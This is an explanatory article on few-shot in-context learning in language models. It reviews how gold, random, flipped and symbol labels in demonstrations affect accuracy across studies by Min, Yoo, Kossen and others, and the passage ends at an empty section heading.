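# What the examples in a few-shot prompt tell a language model

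## What a few-shot prompt contains and how altered labels test it

In-context learning means getting a language model to do a task by putting solved examples in its prompt, without changing its weights (the numbers set during training). A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Given only the sentence "Beautifully shot, and moving to the last scene", the model will probably continue the film review. If four other reviews come first, each followed by "positive" or "negative", the model will probably produce one of those two words instead.

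*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, set out the terms that researchers still use. A demonstration is a solved example in the prompt. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no demonstrations, a one-shot prompt has one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt has as many as fit, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3. The usual alternative at the time was fine-tuning, which updates the model's weights on thousands of labelled examples or more. In a footnote, Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or only recognises one from its training. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, still saw no consensus on how in-context learning works.

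A small prompt for sorting film reviews will serve as the running example. It has four demonstrations and one unsolved case:

```
Review: A warm, funny film with a wonderful cast. Sentiment: positive
Review: Two hours I will not get back. Sentiment: negative
Review: The plot makes no sense and the jokes fall flat. Sentiment: negative
Review: I left the cinema smiling. Sentiment: positive
Review: Beautifully shot, and moving to the last scene. Sentiment:
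```

### From a prompt to a label

Write x₁ for the first review and y₁ for its label, and so on up to xₖ and yₖ, with x for the review that still needs a label. The prompt is then the sequence (x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x), and here k is 4. Call the set of possible labels C. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, use this notation and take the label with the highest probability as the model's prediction:

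prediction = argmax over y in C of P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x)

("Argmax" means the y for which the quantity is largest.) This is called direct scoring. For the film prompt, it compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" after the final "Sentiment:". When a candidate answer is several words long, its probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. This puts long answers at a disadvantage, so Brown and colleagues mostly compared the probability per piece.

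There is also a way to run the comparison backwards. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, choose the label that makes the review itself most probable:

prediction = argmax over y in C of P(x | y₁, x₁, …, yₖ, xₖ, y)

Channel scoring chooses the label y that makes the input x most probable. Bayes' rule, P(y | x) = P(x | y) P(y) / P(x), justifies this. P(x) is the same for every label, so it doesn't affect the choice. Min, Lewis and colleagues also assume that the labels are equally likely beforehand, so P(y) drops out too, leaving only P(x | y). In the prompt, each label comes before its review. The experimenter puts "positive" at the end, measures the probability the model gives the words "Beautifully shot, and moving to the last scene", and then does the same with "negative".

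In theory the two rules are equivalent, but a real language model's probabilities for two differently ordered texts need not obey Bayes' rule, so the methods can pick different labels for the same review. Under direct scoring the model predicts the label word from the review, whereas under channel scoring it predicts every word of the review from the label. A change to the labels in the prompt may therefore matter more under one method than under the other, which is a good reason to run both, as the 2022 paper by Min and colleagues does for each of its six models.

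Both rules consider only the labels in C. This subtly helps the model, because it can't be marked wrong for answering "great" or starting another review. Some experimenters let the model write freely instead. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, takes up to three tokens (words or pieces of words) of output, matches the first word to a label, and excludes answers that match no label from the score.

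### Four kinds of information in the same few lines

It is tempting to think of a demonstration as a correct answer and nothing more. In fact Min and colleagues distinguish four things in their 2022 paper that a set of demonstrations can convey, and the film prompt has all of them:

- The distribution of the inputs. The text to expect is a short opinion about a film, and not a tweet about immigration or a line from a contract.
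- The label set. The answers are "positive" and "negative", where they might have been "good" and "bad" or a number of stars.
- The format. A single label follows each review, after the word "Sentiment".
- The pairing. Praise goes with "positive" and complaint with "negative".

Shuffling the four labels among the four reviews changes only the pairing of reviews with labels. It leaves the distribution of the inputs, the label set and the format unchanged. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) also takes it as established that demonstrations affect a model through more than the mapping from input to output.

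Ordinary accuracy cannot show which of these the model used, because different ones can lead to the same answers. Suppose a model labels 90% of new reviews correctly after the prompt above. Its training text presumably contained many film reviews and many uses of the word "positive" near words like "wonderful", so it already has expectations, called its semantic prior, about which inputs go with which label words. The demonstrations may have shown only that the answer should be one of two words, and the model may have used its semantic prior to choose between them. Or the model may have learned from the demonstrations which kinds of review get "positive" and which get "negative".

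Comparing the result with a zero-shot prompt also does not show whether the model learned from how the demonstrations pair inputs with labels. If adding demonstrations raised accuracy from 60% to 90%, the whole gain could come from the label set and the format. Brown and colleagues gave the options in two-way tasks meaningful names, such as "True" and "False" instead of 0 and 1. Someone who wants good answers should probably do the same, but it makes the source of the gain even harder to identify, because the model can also use its semantic prior.

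### Gold, random, flipped and symbol labels

The way out is to break the agreement between the semantic prior and the pairing, while leaving the reviews and the layout alone. Here are the four demonstrations again, with four versions of their labels:

| Review | Gold | Random | Flipped | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warm, funny film with a wonderful cast. | positive | negative | negative | bar |
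| Two hours I will not get back. | negative | negative | positive | foo |
| The plot makes no sense and the jokes fall flat. | negative | positive | positive | foo |
| I left the cinema smiling. | positive | positive | negative | bar |

Gold labels are the correct ones from the dataset.

Random labels are drawn from the true label set without looking at the review. Min, Lyu and colleagues used this condition for their disputed finding that random labels reduce accuracy only slightly. With two equally likely labels, about half the demonstrations keep the correct one by chance, as the second and fourth reviews do here, but there is no longer any reliable connection between review and label.

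When labels are flipped, every good review gets "negative" and every bad one "positive". The pairing is as consistent as it was with gold labels and conflicts only with the ordinary meaning of the words. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flip a growing share of the labels, from none to all. On a two-class task, flipping half of them at random is equivalent to the random-label condition.

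With three or more labels, "flipping" needs a rule for which label replaces which. For tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another, Krishna Kumar rotates the labels, so "entailment" becomes "neutral", "neutral" becomes "contradiction", and "contradiction" becomes "entailment". Wei and colleagues left their one six-class dataset out of the flipped experiments. In one variant, Min, Lyu and colleagues give each demonstration an arbitrary wrong label. This is the same as flipping when there are two labels, but with three, the wrong labels follow no fixed mapping that a model could pick up.

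Symbol labels have no meaning for the task, but the prompt uses them consistently. Wei and colleagues, for example, write "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive. The model can still use what it knows about film reviews, but it has to learn from the demonstrations which word means positive. Neutral symbols are hard to find. Pan and colleagues noticed that even "0" tends to suggest "negative", so they draw a new mapping for each prompt, with "0" meaning positive in some prompts and negative in others.

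The words around the demonstrations need the same care. A field name such as "Sentiment:" reveals the task whatever label follows it. Pan and colleagues remove all such wording from their symbol prompts, and Wei and colleagues by default call the two fields "Input" and "Output". Krishna Kumar's prompts open with an instruction to classify the review as POS or NEG, and keep it when the labels flip. A model that then answers POS for a good review may be relying on its semantic prior, or it may be following the instruction, which the flipped demonstrations contradict. I would not treat flipped-label results with and without such an instruction as the same test.

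### Two idealised readers

Two hypothetical readers illustrate the extremes. One uses only the semantic prior and ignores which label goes with which review. The other uses only the pairing of reviews with labels. It knows English well enough to see that one review resembles another, but has no expectation about which reviews should be labeled "positive". Each reader is right 90% of the time when it has the information it needs, and the test has two equally common classes. The figures below are calculated from these assumptions and don't come from an experiment.

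| Labels in the demonstrations | Scored against | Semantic prior only | Pairing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | gold labels | 90% | 90% |
| Random | gold labels | 90% | 50% |
| Flipped | gold labels | 90% | 10% |
| Symbol | the demonstrated code | 50% | 90% |

In the prior-only column, changes to the pairing don't affect the reader, so it stays at 90% until the label words lose their meaning. It then has to guess between "foo" and "bar".

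The pairing-only reader follows flipped labels as easily as gold ones. It gives the flipped label 90% of the time, which counts as wrong against the gold labels, and gives the gold label by mistake the other 10%, so its accuracy is 10%. With random labels, its accuracy averages 50%. Any draw of labels is exactly as likely as the same draw with every label flipped, and flipping the labels also flips the reader's answers, so the gains from lucky draws and the losses from unlucky ones cancel out.

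Real models presumably mix the two. Say a model follows the pairing on a share s of the test reviews and its semantic prior on the rest, with the same 90% reliability. Its accuracy with gold labels is 90% whatever s is, so that score can't be used to find s. With flipped labels its accuracy is (90 − 80s)%, so s can be calculated from the score. But at s = ½ accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing, so scores near 50% are the hardest to interpret.

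The 10% in the table is easy to misread. Wei and colleagues flip the labels in the demonstrations but not in the test cases, so accuracy below 50% means that the model followed the examples, and high accuracy means that it did not. In their illustration, a model that scores 80% with gold labels drops to 20% if it learns the flip perfectly.

Other work scores the opposite way. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) flips the expected answers together with the demonstrations, so the model has to reply "No" where it would otherwise reply "Yes", and a high score means it followed the demonstrations. Wei and colleagues also switch to this convention in an appendix that compares flipped labels with symbol labels. They add that scores under the two conventions do not always sum to 100%, because models sometimes give an answer outside the label set.

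Krishna Kumar avoids the ambiguity by separately reporting how often the model's answers agree with the gold label, with its own zero-shot answer, and with the demonstrated pairing. Agreement with the gold label and agreement with the pairing are the same number when the demonstrations use gold labels, but they can differ when the labels are flipped. The paper also reports a "semantic override rate", which counts answers that match both the gold label and the flipped label. When a task has two labels and the prompt swaps them, no answer can match both, so the rate is zero by definition, however the model behaves.

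### Base and instruction-tuned models

A base model is trained only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is trained further on tasks phrased as instructions, sometimes with demonstrations included. The assistants most people use are instruction-tuned, but much of the early evidence on altered labels comes from base models. Min, Lyu and colleagues used the base version of GPT-3, and Pan and colleagues also chose model versions without instruction tuning. Min, Lyu and colleagues also tested MetaICL, a small model with extra training on prompts made of demonstrations, which makes it somewhat different from both kinds.

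Instruction tuning normally uses answers in natural language, so it could strengthen a model's semantic prior, or it could make the model better at learning the pairing of inputs and labels. With gold labels, either change would raise accuracy. Telling them apart requires altered labels and two models that differ only in instruction tuning. Wei and colleagues therefore compared Google's PaLM with Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version. They chose not to compare GPT-3 with OpenAI's InstructGPT because they could not establish that the two started from the same base model.

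## Random labels and the dispute over whether correct labels matter

In 2022 Min and colleagues gave models demonstrations with random labels, chosen without regard to the inputs, and found that accuracy hardly fell. Such labels should ruin accuracy if a model learns a task from its demonstrations the way an ordinary classifier learns from training data. By the end of 2023, however, two other groups had run their own versions of the experiment, and their models lost more than 30 points on some datasets.

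### The original experiment

Min and colleagues tested six models, which they count as 12 because they used each with both direct and channel scoring. GPT-2 Large and MetaICL have 774 million parameters (weights) each, GPT-J has 6 billion, two fairseq models have 6.7 and 13 billion, and GPT-3 has about 175 billion.

The tests used 26 English datasets, of which 16 are classification tasks, such as sentiment, paraphrase and hate speech, and ten are multiple-choice tasks. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations from the training data, and most runs used five different random draws of them. GPT-3 and the larger fairseq model were too expensive to test this fully, so they were run on only six datasets with three draws. There is therefore much less evidence on the largest models than on the smaller ones.

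Min and colleagues compared three prompts: one without demonstrations, one whose demonstrations had gold labels, and one whose demonstrations had labels drawn uniformly at random from the label set. They scored multiple choice by accuracy and classification by macro-F1. When a model classifies reviews, for example, the F1 score for "positive" combines the share of its "positive" answers that are right with the share of positive reviews it found. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

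Demonstrations with gold labels usually beat no demonstrations. Replacing the gold labels with random ones lowered nearly every model's score by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. MetaICL's score fell by only 0.1 to 0.9 points. Min and colleagues suspect that its extra training on few-shot prompts taught it to use the simpler parts of a prompt, such as the format, and to ignore how inputs are paired with labels.

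The loss stayed small when they changed the number of demonstrations (0.8 to 1.6 points, with one exception of 4.4 at k = 4) and when they used hand-written prompt templates. Using more than eight demonstrations barely helped, whether the labels were gold or random. They take this as a further hint that the models weren't learning the pairing, since more labelled data should help most with learning it. But the classification half of this check used only MetaICL, which hardly responded to the pairing, so it is weak evidence about ordinary base models.

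If the result holds, someone with unlabelled film reviews could label 16 of them "positive" or "negative" at random, put them in the prompt, and get nearly the same performance as with correct labels.

### When every label is wrong

Random labels on a two-class task are still right half the time, so Min and colleagues also lowered the share of correct labels step by step to zero on nine of the datasets. With every label wrong, MetaICL kept 92% of the improvement from demonstrations in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J kept 97% of the improvement in multiple choice. In classification, GPT-J's score fell by nearly 10 points but was still higher than with no demonstrations.

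The multiple-choice figures are weaker evidence than they look. One of the datasets asks "What creates a valley?" and offers feet, rock, water and sand. A demonstration with the wrong answer "sand" contains no rule that could mislead a model on a different question, such as what blocks sunshine. So a model could attend closely to its demonstrations and still not lose accuracy on the multiple-choice test. In the film prompt, however, making every label wrong flips the labels consistently, and a model could learn that pattern.

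For Min and colleagues, whether language models learn new tasks from a prompt depends on what "learn" means. If it means picking up the correspondence between inputs and labels from the demonstrations, their findings suggest that models do not. If it also includes adapting to the kind of input, the possible answers and the format, then models do learn, and further experiments that removed each of these supported this view. On their account, the demonstrations help the model use its semantic prior. In a reply to the paper's reviewers, they wrote that when the training text rarely shows which inputs go with which labels, random labels are "highly unlikely to work" and practitioners may do better to collect labelled data and fine-tune.

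They also reported results that fit their main finding less well. The averages don't show that GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on Financial PhraseBank, a set of sentences from financial news labelled positive, neutral or negative. Scores also fell clearly on a few hate-speech datasets. In a footnote, they say that under direct scoring, GPT-2, GPT-J and the smaller fairseq model were not significantly better than guessing on many classification datasets. A model that is only guessing can't lose much when the labels become random, so they gave these models less weight in the rest of their analysis.

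### Measuring how much correct labels add

Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that averaging over datasets could hide large effects, and that "barely hurts" is subjective without a measure. They tested GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX on 17 classification datasets, 15 of which Min and colleagues had also used. They kept the number of demonstrations at 16 but used direct scoring as their standard method and accuracy as their standard metric.

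Their first measure, label-correctness sensitivity, is the slope of a straight line. Let s be the percentage of demonstrations with a correct label and y the model's accuracy. They fit

y = β₀ + β₁s

and call β₁ the sensitivity. A value of 0.3 means that each percentage point of correct labels adds about 0.3 points of accuracy.

GPT-J's results on TREC, a dataset that sorts questions by the kind of answer they need (a person, a place, a number and so on), make a convenient example:

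| Correct labels in the demonstrations | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17.92 | 30.20 | 39.00 | 46.88 | 49.24 |

The five percentages differ from their mean by −50, −25, 0, 25 and 50. Multiplying each accuracy by the corresponding difference and adding the products gives −896 − 755 + 0 + 1,172 + 2,462 = 1,983. The squared differences add up to 6,250, so the slope is 1,983 / 6,250, or about 0.32.

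The second measure is the ground-truth label effect ratio, or GLER. It asks what share of the improvement from demonstrations disappears when the labels become random:

GLER = (accuracy with gold labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with gold labels − accuracy with no demonstrations)

GPT-J scored 49.24% on TREC with gold labels, 28.08% with random labels and 21.60% with no demonstrations. Random labels therefore kept only 23% of the gain from gold-labeled demonstrations, which corresponds to a GLER of 0.77 (21.16 / 27.64). MetaICL, by contrast, had kept 92% of its gain even when every label was wrong.

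Yoo and colleagues clip the ratio to between 0 and 1, which hides cases where random labels do worse than no demonstrations. On SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences much like the running example, GPT-NeoX's accuracy was 74.5% with no demonstrations, 88.3% with gold labels and 84.9% with random labels. This gives a GLER of 0.24, in line with what Min and colleagues found. For GPT-J the same three figures were 75.5%, 90.3% and 53.6%. Random labels left its accuracy more than 20 points lower than no demonstrations did, but clipping reduces the raw ratio of 2.5 to 1.

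Average sensitivity over the 17 datasets reached 0.309, and a straight line fitted the averages well (R² between 0.81 and 0.86). On a two-class task, where random labels are about half correct, a slope of 0.309 means that random labels lower accuracy by about 15 points. Sensitivity varied widely between datasets, from slightly below zero to 0.815 on a hate-speech dataset. There is some doubt about the 0.815, because the accuracies in the paper's full results give slopes of only about 0.72 on GPT-J and 0.75 on GPT-NeoX, though these would still be the highest of any dataset.

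Sensitivity was low mainly on tasks the model could hardly do. On medical question pairs, where the model must decide whether two questions mean the same thing, GPT-J scored 50.9% with all labels correct, which is about chance, and its slope was 0.06. On WNLI, a small and difficult set of sentence pairs, it scored 46.8% and the slope was about zero. An average that includes many such tasks will make correct labels look unimportant, even if they matter a lot on tasks the model does well.

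Yoo and colleagues also found that channel scoring, longer task descriptions in the prompt, and calibration, a correction for the model's built-in preference for some label words, lowered sensitivity. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 1 to 16 raised it. Sensitivity also rose with model size up to GPT-J's 6 billion parameters and then levelled off, although the researchers had thought that larger models might be less sensitive because they have more prior knowledge to use. The GPT-3 part of this comparison rests on one run over six datasets.

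Wrong labels can lower a model's accuracy even if it learns nothing from them, so a fall in accuracy does not by itself show that the model learned the pairing. This seems to be what happened with GPT-J on SST-2, where its accuracy was 49.4% with every label wrong. If it had learned the reversed rule, it would have scored far below 50%, and if it had ignored the labels, it would have stayed near 75%. Its macro-F1 was 33.7, almost exactly what a model gets by giving every review the same label (an F1 of about 67 for one class and 0 for the other).

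### Probabilities as well as right answers

Accuracy reflects only which label the model gives the highest probability. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) argued that this is too coarse and examined the probabilities themselves. They tested the LLaMa, LLaMa-2 and Falcon families, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, on nine classification datasets.

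They also used many more demonstrations, as many as fitted into the prompt, which was up to 140 for LLaMa-2 on SST-2. A language model computes a prediction at every position of a text, so one pass through a prompt with 140 labelled reviews gives the prediction for the second review after one demonstration, for the third after two, and so on. They could therefore trace the whole curve with little compute, and they averaged it over 500 random sets of demonstrations.

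Their main measure is the average log likelihood, the mean of ln P(correct label) over the test cases. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on every review when the demonstrations have gold labels, and 0.57 when they have random ones. Its accuracy is 100% in both cases because both probabilities are more than half, but its average log likelihood falls from −0.05 to −0.56.

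Kossen and colleagues found that random labels lowered LLaMa-2-70B's average log likelihood on SST-2 by 0.51. Since e^(−0.51) is about 0.6, random labels multiplied the probability of the right label by about 0.6 on (geometric) average. On AG News, which sorts news stories into four topics, the loss was 0.80, a factor of about 0.45. LLaMa-2-70B's log likelihood fell on all nine datasets. Random labels also almost always hurt the other models significantly in cases where they beat guessing with correct labels. Performance sometimes improved over the first few examples despite random labels, which Kossen and colleagues attribute to the model recognising the task. Even then, it stayed well below the same model's performance with correct labels.

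"In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning" tested and rejected the hypothesis that predictions do not depend at all on which label goes with which input. Further evidence against the hypothesis came from a task built from its authors' own private messages and from runs with flipped labels.

Kossen and colleagues give four reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect from random labels. Accuracy and F1 can miss changes in probability. Sixteen demonstrations are too few to show the full effect. Larger models react more strongly, and only one of the earlier models, GPT-3, had more than 20 billion parameters. Finally, some of the earlier results may have been so close to guessing that random labels could hardly make them worse.

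### How both sets of results can be right

The switch from accuracy to probabilities explains less of the disagreement than Kossen and colleagues' emphasis on it suggests. Their appendix also reports accuracy, and the damage to LLaMa-2-70B is clear there too, with a loss of 34.8 points on SST-2 and 24.4 on AG News. Probabilities do reveal damage that accuracy mostly misses in some weaker models. Falcon-7B-Instruct, for instance, lost only 3.6 points of accuracy on SST-2, while the probability of the right label fell by about an eighth.

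A more important cause is that random labels change the proportions of the labels. Most posts in a typical hate-speech dataset are not hateful, so most gold labels in the prompt are "non-hate". If the experimenter draws new labels with equal probability, half or more of the demonstrations carry a rare label. The model may then give that label more often because it has seen it more often. Min and colleagues noticed this, and when they drew the random labels in their usual proportions, the loss under channel scoring shrank from 1.9 to 1.3 points for MetaICL and from 5.0 to 3.5 for GPT-J.

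Yoo and colleagues ran a similar control, in which they shuffled the gold labels among the 16 inputs of each prompt. They say little about it, but their full results contain the figures, and these go a long way towards reconciling the two papers. The table below is calculated from them, for GPT-J with direct scoring. The first row averages 14 datasets that Min and colleagues also used. (A fifteenth is missing because its row in the GPT-J results repeats another dataset's numbers exactly.)

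| Points lost compared with gold labels | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, shuffled | Macro-F1, random | Macro-F1, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 shared datasets | 17.3 | 3.1 | 10.2 | 4.1 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 36.7 | 26.2 | 48.5 | 34.5 |
| TREC (question types) | 21.2 | 18.8 | 18.4 | 16.5 |

The two groups' data are much closer than their papers' titles suggest. On the shared datasets, random labels lower accuracy by 17.3 points, far more than the 0 to 5 points Min and colleagues reported. But Min and colleagues used macro-F1, and by that measure the loss is 10.2 points with random labels and 4.1 with shuffled labels.

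The original experiment's 26 datasets did not include SST-2 or TREC. On both, the loss remains large regardless of the metric or the kind of wrong label. SST-2 has two labels that are about equally common, so a change in label proportions can't explain much of the loss there. GPT-J also scored 90% on SST-2 with gold labels, which left room for a large drop. These figures are rough because each is based on five draws of demonstrations. On SST-2, accuracy with shuffled labels had a standard deviation of 18 points.

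Shuffling also tests the pairing imperfectly, because it leaves many labels correct. If 89% of the posts are "non-hate", a shuffled label is still right about 80% of the time (0.89² + 0.11²). A label drawn with equal probability from four options is right only 25% of the time. A prompt with "random labels" can therefore have mostly correct or mostly wrong labels, depending on the dataset and how the experimenter draws them.

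The hate-speech dataset with the highest sensitivity shows how misleading this can be. GPT-J's accuracy there was 14.0% with all labels wrong and 80.5% with all correct. But it was 87.7% with shuffled labels and 89.5% with no demonstrations, which is what a model scores by always giving the most common label, so correct pairing did not improve accuracy. Yoo and colleagues suspected this problem and repeated the test on four unbalanced hate-speech datasets, using equal numbers of demonstrations per label. The average slope across the four fell from about 0.58 to 0.308 for GPT-J and from about 0.63 to 0.189 for GPT-NeoX, with the earlier averages calculated from their original figures. This suggests that perhaps half or more of the effect was due to the label proportions. The rest still has to be explained by the pairing, or at least by the correctness of the labels.

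This objection does not apply to Kossen and colleagues, who drew their random labels from the training set and so roughly kept its label proportions. I think their losses on SST-2 and AG News are the best evidence in the dispute that the pairing of inputs with labels itself matters.

The size of the loss also depends on the scoring method. Min and colleagues' loss of nearly 14 points on Financial PhraseBank came from GPT-J with channel scoring. In Yoo and colleagues' runs, the same model lost 36 points of macro-F1 on the same dataset with direct scoring. Some of this gap may come from small differences in the prompts and from Yoo and colleagues not correcting for label length, but it agrees with their direct comparison of the two methods. Channel scoring makes the model predict the whole input sentence, and Yoo and colleagues suggest that this makes it rely more on its general knowledge of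 language and less on the prompt. For example, most of the words in "Beautifully shot, and moving to the last scene" are equally predictable whichever label comes before them.

Random labels should do more harm as the number of demonstrations grows, for a simple statistical reason. With 16 coin-toss labels on a two-class task, 10 or more will be correct in about 23% of prompts. Such a prompt looks like a set of real labels with some mistakes. With 140 labels, the share of correct ones will almost always be close to one half, and a good learner ought to conclude that the labels are unrelated to the reviews. Kossen and colleagues make the related point that a capable model might recognise the answers as random and imitate that. In that case, the fall in performance is a sign that the model has learned successfully from the prompt.

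Still, large losses don't require long prompts or large models. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, lost its 36.7 points on SST-2 with 16 demonstrations. Among the LLaMa-2 models, the loss of log likelihood on SST-2 was similar at 7 billion parameters (0.42) and 70 billion (0.51). Size made more difference on harder tasks. The loss grew from 0.03 to 0.29 on medical question pairs, and from 0.03 to 0.22 on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. The small models struggled to beat guessing on such tasks even with correct labels. So a good part of the apparent effect of size may just be that larger models can do more of the tasks, and so have performance to lose.

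Min and colleagues' averages are probably sound for the datasets, metric and models they used, and in many settings demonstrations do keep much of their benefit even with bad labels. But the broader reading, that models ignore which label goes with which input, has not held up. Correct labels matter most where the model does the task well, under direct scoring, and with many demonstrations. These conditions hold in most of the situations where people would want to use a few-shot prompt.

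### Newer models

Most of this evidence comes from base models released between 2019 and 2023, and there has been little direct replication since. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, reports reproducing the random-label result on six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. The paper's main finding is that accuracy can collapse when all eight demonstrations have the same label. In one task, the model reads a short description and answers "dog" or "cat". When every demonstration was labelled "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs fell to 12% or less in all six models. Qwen3-8B still got 42% of the dog descriptions right with seven "cat" labels out of eight, but none with eight.

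This is the most extreme example of the effect of label proportions. It is less convincing as a replication of the 2022 result, because four of the six models scored only 51% to 60% on this two-way task even with balanced labels. Their scores had little room to fall when the labels were random.

*When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) comes closer to the original experiment. It shuffles the labels among audio clips for two models that take sound as input, Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal. Both models followed the required answer format as well as before the shuffle, and the paper concludes that such models mostly learn the label set and the format from their demonstrations. But following a format is much easier than answering correctly, and it would be surprising if it required correct labels.

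Other recent work supports the view that correct labels matter, but it changes the labels systematically instead of randomly. *Learn to Select* (2025) reverses the labels or replaces them with arbitrary symbols, and finds that correctness can affect performance substantially. It wrongly cites Yoo and colleagues as having found the contrary. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had Mistral-7B and Llama-3.3-70B classify political texts. They held the demonstrations fixed and changed only the labels, for example by swapping "protest" and "rally", and the models' answers shifted towards the new labels.

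Mishra and colleagues also changed how the demonstrations are chosen, which could matter more in practice than the age of the models. Min and colleagues chose theirs at random, but many current systems search a labelled collection for the examples most similar to the test case. On the two tasks where this search helped substantially, Mishra and colleagues could recover 74% to 93% of the improvement without a language model, by taking the most common label among the retrieved examples. When the labels of similar examples come this close to giving the answer, there is little reason to expect random labels to be harmless. Chen, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Label Consistency of In-Context Learning*, likewise got better results by selecting similar demonstrations whose labels agree than by selecting for similarity alone.

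A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no random-label experiment on a current frontier model. The largest models with published results are still GPT-3, on a handful of datasets, and LLaMa-2-70B. Kossen and colleagues expected labels to matter more as models become more capable, and results on the harder tasks give this some support. But Yoo and colleagues found that sensitivity to labels leveled off above 6 billion parameters, and neither group tested the heavily instruction-tuned assistants that people now prompt with examples. Such a model might detect that the labels are random and disregard them, or it might follow them.

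## What the example inputs, the label set and the format contribute

Random labels usually lower accuracy somewhat, but demonstrations with random labels often still beat a prompt with no demonstrations. That gain must come from something other than the pairing of inputs with correct labels. Min and colleagues tested the remaining candidates (the inputs, the label set and the format) by damaging one at a time.

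### Taking the demonstrations apart

They used MetaICL and GPT-J, each with direct and channel scoring, on five classification and four multiple-choice datasets. For the film prompt, their conditions would look like this:

| Condition | One demonstration | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Two hours I will not get back. → positive | inputs, label set, format |
| Unrelated inputs | The council will vote on the new bridge in May. → positive | label set, format |
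| Random words as labels | Two hours I will not get back. → wave | inputs, format |
| Inputs only | Two hours I will not get back. | inputs |
| Labels only | positive | label set |

None of these conditions keeps the correct pairing of inputs and labels, so the random-label prompt is the baseline for the prompts with unrelated inputs and those with random words. "Format" here means only that every input has a label.

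For the unrelated inputs, Min and colleagues drew random sentences of about the same length as the test input from a collection of news text, and gave each a random label from the true set. In three of the four set-ups, prompts with these inputs scored 3 to 16 points lower than prompts with real inputs and random labels. In the fourth, MetaICL with direct scoring, the score hardly changed. On multiple choice, GPT-J with direct scoring did worse with the unrelated inputs than with no demonstrations.

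Their explanation is that inputs of the right kind bring the task closer to ordinary language modelling. In training, a model mostly sees text that continues in the same vein, so a film review is more familiar after other film reviews than after local news. But the replacement inputs were extreme. In one of their sample prompts, a description of a lithograph for sale appears where a sentence about company finances should be. People who write prompts are more likely to face a small mismatch, such as book reviews before a film review, and these results don't show how much that lowers performance.

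In an extra test, Min and colleagues replaced every demonstration input with the test input itself. The film prompt would then repeat "Beautifully shot, and moving to the last scene" with a random label each time. Although these inputs matched the test case exactly, this did significantly worse than most other kinds of demonstrations. They suspect that a sentence repeated so often looks like part of the separator between examples.

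The random words came from a list of 61,569 English words. Each task used as many words as it has labels, and these were assigned to the inputs at random. Unlike symbol labels, the words follow no consistent pairing that a model could learn. Replacing labels picked at random from the task's real label set with random words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points with direct scoring. With channel scoring, scores fell by only 0 to 2 points and sometimes rose.

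The two methods differ in what the model has to predict. Suppose the four film reviews carry the labels "wave" and "unanimity". Under direct scoring, the model predicts what follows the final "Sentiment:", and the demonstrations make "wave" and "unanimity" more likely. But the experimenter compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative", which the demonstrations don't use as labels. Under channel scoring, the model predicts a film review instead of a label, so the other reviews in the prompt help, but showing which labels are possible helps little.

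Performance under direct scoring fell even on multiple-choice tasks, where each question has its own options and there is no fixed label set. Min and colleagues suggest that the answers within such a dataset still share a recognisable type. One of their datasets has many answers like "Bolts" and "Screws", and a model can learn from a few demonstrations that it should name an everyday object.

### What survives when the format stays

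To test the format, Min and colleagues split up the input-label pairs, giving the model either 16 inputs without labels or 16 labels without inputs. Both prompts did about as badly as one with no demonstrations, or worse. After a list of unlabeled film reviews, for example, the most likely continuation is another review rather than a label.

The same inputs or labels become useful again once each has a partner, even a meaningless one. As with the wrong labels, Min and colleagues report how much of the gain from demonstrations survives. These are their figures for the set-ups that kept the most:

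| Demonstrations | Model and scoring | Classification | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentences, random true labels | MetaICL, direct | 95% | 82% |
| Real inputs, random English words | MetaICL, channel | 82% | 86% |
| Real inputs, random English words | GPT-J, channel | 87% | 75% |

The condition behind the 95% figure kept the format but also drew its labels from the true label set, so the prompt still indicated which answers were possible. No condition kept only the format, which would have required pairing unrelated sentences with random words as labels. The table supports the claim that the format and one other ingredient can be nearly enough, provided that ingredient is the one the scoring method depends on. The table omits GPT-J with direct scoring, the set-up closest to how people normally prompt a base model. Its performance fell both with unrelated inputs and with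 random words as labels.

The 95% also comes from MetaICL, which is unusual because it had extra training on few-shot prompts. The pairing had little effect on it under either scoring method, nor did the kind of input under direct scoring or the label set under channel scoring. Min and colleagues hypothesize that the extra training taught the model to rely on whatever is easiest to use. They expect the format to be easier to use than the pairing, and the kind of text the model must generate to be easier than the kind it only reads. This would explain the results, since the model generates the label in direct scoring and the input in channel scoring.

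This is reasonable, but they did not test it by varying the training. One likely contributor is that labels in ordinary datasets are mostly correct and meaningful words. A model trained on such prompts can often reach the right answer from its semantic prior once the prompt shows the options, so it has little need to infer how the examples pair inputs with labels.

### How far the label position restricts the answer

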